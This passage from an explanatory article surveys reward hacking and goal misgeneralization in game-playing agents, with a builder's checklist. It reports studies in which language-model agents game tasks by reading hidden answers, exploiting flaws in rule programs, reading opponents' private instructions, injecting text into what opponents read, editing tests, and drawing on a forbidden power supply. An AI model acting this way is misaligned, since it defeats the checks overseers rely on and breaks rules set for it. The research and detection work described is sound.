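An agent that acts at random scores 210 in Doom, so the agents with nearly perfect simulated scores were slightly worse than random. At the lowest temperature, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent had nothing to learn. The noisier simulation at a temperature of 1.15 was harder than the real game and produced the best agent, although that agent's scores varied widely. At 1.30, the simulation was so erratic that the agent learned less.

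Errors also accumulate. If each simulated step has a 1% chance of departing from the real game, 82% of 20-step simulations stay accurate, but only 37% of 100-step ones do. Agents of this kind therefore usually train on simulations of 15 to 20 steps that start from real game states.

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) trained a policy to play a battle arena game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's towers and base. The policy trained only inside a world model, then played the real game against its built-in computer opponent. The simulations ran for 1,400 steps. With the game's normal reward and short episodes, the policy won no real games. Longer episodes, a reward for winning and a lower reward for gaining experience raised its win rate to 34% from one side of the map.

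Further training then repeatedly ruined the policy. In two runs, it went from winning about 30 of 60 real games to winning between zero and eight within a few updates. The world model gave too much reward for safely collecting experience, and the reward penalized dying, so the policy learned to avoid fights. No measurement inside the simulation clearly showed the decline. In the real games, wins, kills and deaths fell almost together.

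The world model had seemed accurate on the recordings used to train it, but on the policy's own games it predicted 1.79 times as many destroyed towers as there really were. Kieto began retraining the model continuously on the policy's latest real games, removed the penalty for dying, and penalized the policy for differing too much from the version that had done best in real games. The final policy won 70% of 600 new games from the same side. It never won from the other side, but neither did the game's own program.

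In a separate comparison that changed only the world model, using the retrained one raised the win rate from 49% to 58%. Stunned heroes still hardly ever appeared in the simulation, and this gap affected how the policy played. Only 7% of the policy's kills followed a stun, compared with 26% for the game's own program.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), researchers trained simulators of a four-legged robot on 10,000 rows of recorded data, none of which contained a fall. At most 0.2% of the simulated episodes ended in a fall. When the researchers ran policies trained in these simulators in a conventional physics simulator, the robot fell in all 80 episodes. Builders of learned simulators therefore have to include recordings of failure, or the agent will have no reason to avoid failing.

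Agents can also exploit loopholes in a simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents to interact with a language model that played a customer or other user. The agents learned phrasings that drew favourable replies from that particular model, so their training reward rose while their real competence fell. Using more varied simulated users reduced the problem.

Another approach is to give less weight to doubtful predictions. In *HaWMPO* (2026), a separate network estimates how far each short clip of simulated video is likely to be from reality, and clips with larger estimated errors have less influence on the robot's training. This helps only where the estimates are reliable.

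Agents trained inside a world model can still learn skills that work in the actual game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, without practice in the game. The agent's world model predicted the game's objects and rules much more accurately than earlier models did.

### A checklist for builders

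These cases suggest several checks, most of them cheap compared with a long training run:

1. Record the position and speed of every agent and object. Look for anything outside the playing area, faster than the rules should allow, or missing.
2. Record which program issued each command and whether it had any effect. This would have exposed the StarCraft agents on the first day.
3. Base the check for success on the game's internal state instead of the display, and add something the agent must have done on the way, such as reaching the right dungeon level.
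4. Try to pass the check without doing the task, by hand or with a simple script.
5. Watch recordings of the highest-scoring episodes, and of episodes from just after any sudden rise in reward.
6. If the agent trains in a learned simulator, test it regularly in the real game and compare the two on the agent's own play.
7. After each fix, confirm that an honest player can still succeed. Keep a recording of the exploit and replay it on every later version.

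Language models can now do part of the work of finding and fixing loopholes. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one model tries to pass a task's check without doing the task, a second repairs the check, and a third confirms that a legitimate solution still passes. The tasks are mostly computing work, but the method would suit games too. Repairs can also carry over between tasks. For one programming task, the final check consisted entirely of code that the system had written for 13 other tasks.

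### Whether the patching ends

Some fixes create new loopholes. The walls that stopped the hiders from running away also gave them a corner through which to push the ramps. It is less clear whether a fix led to a new exploit in the StarCraft case. Dharna and colleagues say that the agents began leaving the area after a patch stopped them from farming shields, but Foerster places this behavior in the first experiments without reward shaping. The two exploits may have come from different reward schemes.

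Longer training also uncovers more loopholes. Baker and colleagues trained for 34 hours before hiders began locking up the ramps. At that rate, box surfing would have taken about four days to appear, so a builder who stopped after two days would have missed it. Better agents also find more loopholes, as the NetHack case shows, because they regularly reach situations that weaker ones almost never do. Agents may go through many training runs without finding a bug that depends on precise timing, like the one in Q*bert.

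Patching can still greatly reduce exploits. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests language-model agents on multi-step tasks, hardening the environments cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% with no measurable loss of real success. But a training run may include millions of episodes, and reinforcement learning will strengthen any exploit it finds, however rare it was at first. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), the search for exploits stops when its budget runs out, or earlier if another condition is met, such as the attacking model failing to find a new exploit. Such a failure is good evidence that attackers of similar ability would also find nothing new, but a stronger attacker might.

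There is a theoretical reason to expect that learned simulators will always have loopholes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the definition of hackable rewards, calling a simulator exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real game. Over large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies can make a useful proxy reward safe, but it doesn't guarantee a safe simulator. Under a looser definition, exploitation is avoidable if the agent plans over a short enough horizon, which fits the usual practice of keeping simulations short. As with hackable rewards, a simulator counts as exploitable even if the reversal is one that training may never find.

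So a builder with one game, one algorithm and a fixed training budget can reasonably hope to reach a version of the game in which the agent does the intended task. A larger budget or a better algorithm is a reason to repeat the checks.

Closing every unexpected route could also block useful strategies. Agents in hide-and-seek got no direct reward for using boxes or ramps, yet the search that produced box surfing also produced shelters, ramp climbing and hiders who divided the building work. OpenAI says its researchers hadn't known that the environment supported some of the strategies.

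A rule that seems obviously right can exclude good play. Diplodocus, Meta's program for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, once gave up all of England's home territory, which left it unable to build new units. It recovered and finished in a very strong position. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who described the game to Dharna and colleagues, now worries less about defending his home territory. If the builders had ended training episodes whenever a player lost its home territory, the program could not have learned that strategy.

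## Testing what the agent has learned

An environment with no known loopholes can still produce an agent that does the wrong thing, and the agent's reward may not show this. The builder can log a separate measure of the goal, watch recordings of play, change details that shouldn't affect how the agent plays, change rules that should, and then repeat these checks with a stronger agent. Each check generally takes more work than the one before, but can catch problems that earlier ones miss.

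### A second measure of the goal

The simplest check, described earlier, is to record a measure of the real goal that plays no part in the reward. If the reward keeps rising while this measure levels off or falls, that is a sign of trouble.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, the study of nine flawed proxies mentioned earlier, found such a split in Riverraid, a game in which a plane flies over a river shooting enemies. The true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, and the proxy penalized movement too little. Both rewards rose at first, but with more training the proxy reward kept rising while the true reward fell. A builder who compared them only early in training would have thought the proxy was sound.

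In another experiment in the study, a policy controls a few self-driving cars in simulated traffic where a slip road joins a highway. The main aim is to keep journeys short, but the policy is rewarded for the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Larger ones learned to stop their cars on the slip road so the highway traffic never had to slow down.

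Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two want to join. If the two merge, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and cover a kilometre in 50 seconds. If the two stop, the other 18 can travel at 25 metres per second, which raises the average speed of all 20 cars to 22.5. But if the two take ten minutes to cover their kilometre, the average journey time rises to 96 seconds.

Checking in advance that the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together does not rule out reward hacking. The researchers measured this correlation over 30 episodes for each of several policies. In the slip-road case it was negative, which would have been a warning. In the other cases it was positive, often strongly, and reward hacking still occurred in some of them. A correlation describes only the episodes that one policy produces, and training may lead to a policy that produces very different ones.

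The second measure must not share the reward's flaw. If a builder logged progress in Super Mario Galaxy from the same memory value that determines the reward, a glitch in that value would raise both. An independent measure can expose even a bug that nobody suspected. In a second Riverraid experiment, the researchers rewarded the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and used the game's score as the true reward. Some agents exploited a bug that halted the plane at the beginning of the level while the simulator kept running. These agents earned a high reward, but a halted plane passes no checkpoints, so its score should reveal the problem.

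A small drop in win rate may be due to chance. A win rate of 60% over 100 games has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a drop to 55% is weak evidence of a real change. With 1,000 games, the standard error is about 1.5 points.

### Watching the agent play

A falling measure doesn't explain what the agent is doing instead. In StarCraft and hide-and-seek, researchers recognized the exploits by watching the games.

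Randomly chosen recordings can miss an exploit. The Q*bert agent that made the platforms blink scored highly in only eight of its 30 test games, so someone who watched three at random would have had a 38% chance of missing the trick. Watching the highest-scoring game would have revealed it. If an exploit occurs in 1% of episodes, someone who watches 50 random recordings has about a 60% chance of never seeing it.

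High-scoring games don't show every problem, though. In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rebuilt Breakout so that a researcher can stop a game, edit it and let the agent continue. They noticed that an agent sometimes kept the ball in the exact centre of the screen, repeatedly hitting it with the middle of the paddle without making progress. If a survival bonus were the only reward, that would be perfect play. A builder should also watch the agent's longest stretches without points to find cases like this.

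People can also read more into a recording than it shows. In Breakout, a player can dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball through it, so that it bounces along the top and quickly removes many bricks. The researchers who built the original DQN agent speculated that it was learning to do this. Foley and colleagues tested the idea on two agents of their own, one trained for 10 million steps and the other for 50 million. The second averaged 777 of a possible 864 points.

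Researchers set up boards on which a tunnel was complete except for one brick, a different one each time, and measured how long each of two agents took to hit it. An agent that had learned to use tunnels should have aimed for that brick wherever it was. Instead, one agent favoured the right side of the screen and the other the centre column, regardless of the board. This rules out a general tunnelling strategy for these two agents, though not for the original DQN, which used a different learning algorithm.

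The same agents did better when the researchers changed the ball's starting angle. The agent that trained longer could clear a whole level from angles it may never have seen in training, although not reliably. Neither result was visible in the average score.

### Changing what should not matter

A clear example of this check comes from CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach.

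The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. During training, running right and fetching the coin had always earned the same reward, so the reward did not favour either behaviour. A log of coins collected during training would not have revealed the problem.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it by accident if the coin is in its path. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent would pass through an invisible coin. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, shows why such a comparison is necessary. Its standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one recording, the standard agent keeps jumping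 against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

The agents might have learned to head for the end wall rather than to run to the right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time.

The agent's own value estimates would have been misleading about what it had learned. The learning algorithm trains two networks, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how much reward will follow. The second network's estimates were highest just before the agent passed through the wall, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that their CoinRun agent did not represent the coin internally. Letting the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations improved its results, but when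 the decision to ask depended on its internal state, it asked only after making a mistake.

A little variety in training can prevent the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at fetching it elsewhere. This happened even though ignoring the coin would lower an agent's average reward in such training by only 1%, assuming that running right hits a random coin about half the time. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which the coins were spread over the last 20% of the level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

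Varied training doesn't always work so easily. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

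Agents can learn a subtler shortcut in Pong. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle is nearly as good a guide as the ball. Delfosse and colleagues reported in 2024 that Pong agents had learned to track the opponent's paddle. An agent can win normal games this way, and a recording would look like good play. A builder can test for the shortcut by hiding the paddle or holding it still. A motionless opponent should be easier to beat, but an agent that relies on the opponent's movements can no longer use them to decide where to move.

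*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to a set of modified Atari games. Agents using several algorithms and network designs did far worse on simplified versions of the games they had trained on, while people did not. The human results show that the changes had not made the games harder.

Training sometimes leaves it unclear what an agent should do in a test. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the builder wanted the agent to seek the colour or the shape.

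### Wrong reward or wrong goal

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization. In a new situation, the agent still acts capably but gets little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. "Goal" here describes a pattern of behaviour and doesn't imply a conscious aim. In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent gets a high reward for doing something the builder didn't want.

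A builder can usually tell the two apart by continuing to calculate the training reward on the changed levels:

| Result on the changed levels | Likely problem | What to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High reward, but the agent misses the builder's goal | The reward is wrong | The reward |
| Low reward, although the agent plays competently | The agent learned the wrong goal | The variety of the training levels |
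| Low reward, and the agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly | Its skills don't carry over | The amount and variety of practice |

A recording alone may not settle the question. If the builder had rewarded every step to the right, the agent would also have run past the moved coin, but earned full reward for doing so. Varying the coin's position would not help in that case, because the reward would still favour running right.

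The formal definition separates competent pursuit of a wrong goal from plain incompetence. It compares two explanations for τ, the path an agent takes. In one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function R. In the other, it comes from a "device", a policy with no particular goal. Averaging over the possible reward functions gives

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

where η(R) is how plausible each reward function seemed beforehand. A similar sum over devices gives p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new situation is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average.

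Langosco and colleagues calculated both values in a small grid world. One policy walked to the place where the goal used to be, and its path was about 8 million times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. Another policy had memorized a route and acted at random when it started somewhere else. The calculation gave a 7% probability that its path came from an agent with a goal. These results match what an observer would conclude, but the method becomes impractical in larger games. A builder will usually have to judge competence from recordings and measures such as survival time.

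### Changing lives, time limits and points

Other changes ought to alter the way the agent plays, and here the builder looks for behaviour that stays the same.

In a maze game that Langosco and colleagues adapted, the agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. With three chests and six keys, for example, the agent needed only three keys, but it routinely collected all six before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen.

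A builder can do the same with lives. In the simplified Road Runner described earlier, dying on purpose near the end of Level 1 benefits the agent only if it has a life to spare. The builder can edit the game so that the agent arrives there with one life left. If it goes on to Level 2, its behaviour depends on the number of lives. If it dies anyway, it has probably learned a fixed routine for that stretch of road. The builder should first check that the number of lives is still readable after the program shrinks the image, because an agent can't respond to something it doesn't observe.

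Changing a time limit allows a more exact prediction. In the invented boat race with a deadline of 400 steps, the best plan was to circle through the targets until about 200 steps remained, then head for the finish. If the builder extends the deadline to 600 steps, an agent that can see the clock should head for the finish at about step 400. An agent that still leaves at step 200 has learned when to leave under the training deadline, but not how that depends on the time remaining.

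Testing how point values affect what an agent learns requires new training. A trained policy normally receives no reward during a test, so changing the values can't affect its actions unless the score appears in its observations. The builder has to train several agents with each set of values and compare them.

The calculations in earlier sections then become predictions. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the finish line 200 steps away, the boat should circle if finishing earns 500 points and race if it earns 1,000. If agents trained with the larger reward still circle, the size of the reward is probably not the main obstacle. They may never have reached the finish line during training, in which case the reward for finishing could not have affected what they learned.

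### Repeating the checks with stronger agents

A reward that works for a weak agent can fail for a strong one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested this by increasing the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. The environments included a traffic simulation, the game Riverraid, a simulated epidemic in which the agent managed restrictions, and a simulated patient to whom the agent gave insulin.

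| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward falls as networks grow? | Sudden shift in behaviour? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short journeys | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalizes harm to health too little | No | No |
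| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalizes movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Measures health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In four of the nine cases, the decline came with an abrupt change in the agent's behavior. For example, the larger networks stopped merging. A builder who tested several small networks and extrapolated the trend would not have predicted the change.

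Some of the five declines are clearer failures than others. The larger insulin policies reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and count as failures only because the true reward was the cost of treatment. The larger epidemic policies kept both intensive-care use and restrictions low by acting early, but lost points for the political damage of imposing restrictions before the danger was visible. The traffic cases are clearer, because passengers stuck on a slip road are worse off.

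A builder should vary training time and the agent's controls as well as network size, because a larger network is only one way to make an agent stronger. The Riverraid proxy that penalized movement too little looks safe in the table, but it led to worse results after longer training. In the traffic environment, letting the policy control acceleration more precisely lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

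Greater skill can also help. In the Riverraid experiment that discouraged shooting, agents with more parameters steered better and survived longer. They fired less often but scored more points because they passed more checkpoints.

Before releasing an agent, it makes sense for the builder to train at least one that is larger or has practised longer and run the same checks on it. If the checks find no problems, that shows the reward worked as intended for the stronger agent and gives some safety margin for the weaker one. It doesn't guarantee that the reward will work for an agent stronger than both.

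### Automatic detection

Researchers have tried to automate some of this work, since nobody can watch millions of episodes. One approach compares a new policy with an older one that people have checked. At regular points in the new agent's play, the program compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. One measure of the difference, the Hellinger distance, takes the form

distance = ½ · Σ (√p − √q)²

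where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for an action. It is 0 if the policies agree completely and 1 if they never choose the same action. If the older policy jumps 10% of the time and otherwise runs, and the new one does the reverse, the distance is 0.4.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested three such detectors on five sets of traffic and epidemic policies, measuring how often each detector gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. The results ranged from 45% to 89%, and each detector fell below 60% on at least one set. A new policy can also differ greatly from an older one because it plays better, so a detector of this kind would probably have flagged AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol.

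In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) combined six detectors and applied them to 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, including five Atari games. They reported that 78.4% of the flagged episodes were hacks (precision) and that the detectors flagged 81.7% of all hacks (recall). These figures are from the July 2025 version of the paper, which the team revised in January 2026 and renamed *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

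The precision and recall come from only 2,156 episodes, which three experts labelled by hand with high agreement. The other 13,091 had no independent labels, so the researchers counted an episode as a hack if at least three of the six detectors flagged it, a method they acknowledged was circular.

Even the expert labels depend on what each environment was supposed to achieve. A panel of three researchers and two people from industry proposed objectives independently, then rated them over three rounds until they reached a consensus. They chose game completion for Atari and energy efficiency for simulated walking, but both choices are debatable. Asteroids has no final level, and a walking figure trained for speed could fall short of the panel's objective by using a lot of energy. The detectors may therefore be better at finding departures from the panel's objectives than at finding what another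 builder would call a hack.

Two of the detectors also compare the reward with the true objective, so they can work only if the builder already has a measure of that objective. The builder could then learn much of the same by plotting that measure alongside the reward.

The precision would be lower in an environment where hacks are less common. The experts classed 21.3% of their episodes as hacks, and three of the 15 environments existed specifically to provoke them. In 1,000 such episodes, the detectors would catch 174 of 213 hacks and wrongly flag 48 of the 787 honest episodes, a false-alarm rate of about 6.1%. If recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same, the results for rarer hacks are:

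| Share of episodes that are hacks | Hacks in 1,000 episodes | Hacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21.3% | 213 | 174 | 48 | 78% |
| 5% | 50 | 41 | 58 | 41% |
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 60 | 12% |

If 5% of 1,000 episodes involve hacking, more than half the detectors' flags are false alarms, and nine hacks go unnoticed. The detectors still save work, because someone looking for hacks would watch about 99 flagged episodes instead of all 1,000. But a builder who automatically penalized every flagged episode would punish honest play more often than hacking.

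The flags are more informative when the builder counts them across many episodes from one policy. At the same error rates, a policy that never hacks would have about six of every 100 episodes flagged, and one that always hacks about 82. A sudden rise in flags between two saved versions of an agent would therefore be a good reason to watch the later one play. The count can still mislead, because the detectors may flag a legitimate but unusual style of play in every episode.

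Language models can also read the record of an episode and judge whether the agent cheated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested this on programming tasks in which an agent could write the expected answers into its code or edit the test files. Compared with human review, the model's verdicts were highly effective in unambiguous cases. Adding tests that the agent had not seen brought only minimal improvement. Game episodes may be harder to judge, because an agent that steers a boat in circles to score points leaves no edited file as evidence.

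## Language models playing for points and survival

Most of the agents described so far began training with no knowledge of their game, but a language model has already learned about games from a great deal of text. It can usually explain how Wordle works, that lava kills, and what people in stories do when the food runs out. A developer can also describe the stakes to it in words, which a DQN agent could not understand.

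When a model is trained with rewards, each batch of games changes the network, so the earlier arithmetic about bonuses, penalties and loops applies. When a prompt only promises a reward for winning, no reward is given and the network stays the same. The model responds to the promise as it would to any other text, based on its earlier training, so a prompted model that cheats at Wordle did not learn to cheat from that game's rewards.

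### The same boat race, prompted and trained

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tried both approaches on a text version of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test worlds where the agent receives one reward but is evaluated on a second, hidden one. In the Boat Race world, the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures its progress around the course.

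They first prompted four models without stating the goal. Each model received the grid as text, along with the possible actions, and had 50 steps. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back off, and averaged 12.7 on the hidden measure. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and averaged 48.4.

It seems a little unfair to accuse a model of hacking a task that nobody has described to it, so Çağatan and Zhao gave the instruction to complete laps to another version of Qwen3, one that doesn't reason at length before acting. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so the missing instructions had mattered a good deal. That was still less than half the score of the reasoning model, which had no instructions, so the rest of the gap may be due to a lack of skill.

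They then trained smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, these models did badly on both the observed reward and the hidden measure. Afterwards, the two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 in Boat Race but scored close to zero on the hidden measure, because they had learned to go back and forth over one tile. The Qwen3 model that drove proper laps had earned only 24, so switching to laps would have added little to the trained models' observed reward.

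The models also hardly ever tried other strategies. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model play a group of four episodes from the same start and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average, so it can only strengthen strategies that appear in the group. An untrained network tries many different things, but a language model can read the map and goes straight for the nearest reward, so its four episodes tend to look alike. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past moves, and a bonus for more varied output all failed to solve the problem.

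In another world, Island Navigation, the agent loses a point per step until it reaches the goal or falls into the water. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water. The step penalty gave them an incentive to die early, as it had for simpler agents. They also seemed to mistake the water for the goal, perhaps because both end the episode. One run of the largest model learned to reach the goal, but the result did not hold across runs. Çağatan and Zhao trained the larger models at most three times in each world, and stopped some of the runs that needed the most compute before they had fully converged.

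### Reasoning skills from simple games

Training on games can also make a model better at other tasks. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker, and a simple trading game. The same model played both sides and was rewarded only at the end of each game, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Its opponent improved as it did, which gave it a curriculum that nobody had to design.

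One side of a game often has an advantage, so the program kept a running average of the result for each game and each side, and trained the model on the difference:

advantage = result − average result for that side

If the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, because winning is harder when moving second.

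Without these separate averages, the updates were noisier and the model's written reasoning gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing. Its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the separate averages, the reasoning stayed above 1,000 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. The reward for a win is the same whether or not the model reasons about its moves, so it does not directly encourage the model to keep reasoning.

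Training on all three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the average to only 39.7%. Training on the games helped much less for models that had already had more training, adding 2.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 1.4 for a DeepSeek model already trained to reason.

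Training collapsed when the model played an opponent that moved at random. When it trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had found weaknesses in that opponent. Agents in *LOGIGEN* similarly learned which phrases worked on one simulated customer. The researchers couldn't have detected the problem from the win rate alone, because a model that was simply getting better at the game would also have won more often.

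### Loopholes planted on purpose

Counting how often a model cheats is usually hard because someone has to read what it did and decide whether it cheated. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting the loopholes. They took games from the open-source collection TextArena, including Wordle, Sudoku, Battleship and several negotiation games, and gave each model access to simulated computer files alongside the game. The program that runs both the game and the files automatically records whenever a model uses a planted loophole.

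There are four types of loophole. In single-player games, the model may find the answer in a file or use a flaw in the program that enforces the rules. In two-player games, it may find its opponent's private instructions or a way to add text to what the opponent reads.

In the main test, 12 models played each game in five runs of three games, with memory carried over within a run. The hack rate is the share of runs in which a model used a loophole at least once. It averaged 17.2% and ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok-4.1-fast.

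| Loophole | Average hack rate | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the answer | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok-4.1-fast) |
| Using a flaw in the rules program | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini-3.1-pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6-plus) |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
| Altering what the opponent reads | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini-3.1-pro) |

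How a model treats one loophole is a poor guide to how it will treat another. Gemini-3.1-pro was the least likely to use a flaw in the rules and by far the most likely to tamper with what its opponent read. The ranking within each row is also uncertain. Only five games had a flaw in the rules, which gave 25 runs per model, so a rate of 28% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

The team used five of the models to test what makes hacking more likely. In one experiment they made three puzzles harder in five stages, for example by cutting the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two. For most models and puzzles, the hack rate rose at every stage. Even an excellent player will usually lose with two guesses, so an honest model is unlikely to do what the prompt asks. Each combination of model, puzzle and difficulty had only ten runs, which gives a rate of 30% a standard error of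 about 14 points, so the general rise is more convincing than any single figure.

In Wordle, hack rates fell as the team buried the answer deeper among other files. Two models read the answer every time the prompt gave its location, but never when they had to look for it. It's debatable whether opening a file that the prompt points to is cheating.

All five models hacked less when prompted to follow the rules, and even less when explicitly forbidden to use hacks or unintended behaviour, though this did not eliminate hacking.

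Threats had surprisingly little effect on hack rates. The mildest prompt was an instruction to win, a stronger one included a promise of rewards and punishments, and the strongest included a threat to replace the model with another if it lost or played too slowly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-pro hacked less under more pressure. Roth and colleagues have no explanation for this. With ten runs for each model, puzzle and type of prompt, or 30 across the three puzzles, the experiment could have missed a modest effect but would probably have detected a large one.

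In another experiment, three of the models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember the earlier ones. They often needed several games to discover the hidden answer, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the model's memory now contained a method that had worked. The network itself had not changed, so clearing the memory would remove this habit, unlike one learned through training.

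The repetition makes it less likely that the models triggered the loopholes by accident. Some models also wrote in their reasoning that they were about to cheat. Roth and colleagues accept that they can't always establish intent, because a model may open a file out of curiosity or break a rule it hasn't understood. The researchers also deliberately didn't specify in the standard prompts whether the files were off limits, because instructions for real tasks rarely list everything that is forbidden.

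### Points, survival and ethics

In many games, a player can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting other characters. Pan and colleagues built the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023 to measure this in text adventures. It tracks how well an agent achieves its goals, how ethically it behaves and how much power it gains. They found some tension between earning rewards and behaving ethically, and tried several ways to design agents that do well at both.

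In *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025) made survival the goal of a similar game. GPT-4o wrote dangerous situations, each with four choices. A separate copy of GPT-4o decided which choices the player would survive and scored the ethics of each choice from 0 for cruelty to 100 for love. Three agents played 500 situations at each of three levels of danger, followed by a test of 300. Two were small neural networks trained to predict which choices were survivable. The third was GPT-4o, which kept notes on what had happened and condensed them into principles for its prompt.

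GPT-4o predicted survival best, and its choices became slightly more ethical as the danger rose. The correlation was 0.117, so danger accounted for just over 1% of the variation in its ethical scores. The two networks showed no significant relationship between danger and ethics. One of them had a correlation of only 0.030, well within the range of chance, although the paper's introduction describes it as resorting to unethical behaviour under danger.

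The game was also a weak test of whether an agent would sacrifice its ethics to survive, because survival seldom required it. At medium danger, the choices that led to survival had an average ethical score of 51.5, compared with 41.7 for the fatal ones. At high danger, the two averages were almost equal. GPT-4o also had an advantage because it was predicting the verdicts of another copy of itself.

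The conflict is clearer when one of the resources is forbidden. *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) puts four copies of the same model in a simulation where each loses one unit of power per turn and has to last 13 turns. The agents can draw up to five units at a time from a shared battery, or take ten from a grid that, according to the prompt, supplies hospitals and homes. The prompt forbids using the grid and describes it as a major ethical violation. Even when power is scarcest, all four can survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery.

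In 570 runs with 11 models, some models almost never used the grid, while others used it up to 36 times in a run. Nearly half of the models used it substantially more when power was scarce. But some of the heaviest use came when every agent already had enough power to survive without taking any. Four agents need 52 units in total to last 13 turns, and using the grid 36 times yields 360, about seven times as much. An urge to survive doesn't explain taking that much. The models may have treated a larger supply of power as a better score.

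The models that respected the rule had a survival rate of only about 50%, though they could all have survived by cooperating. They almost never transferred power to one another.

### One sentence about a game

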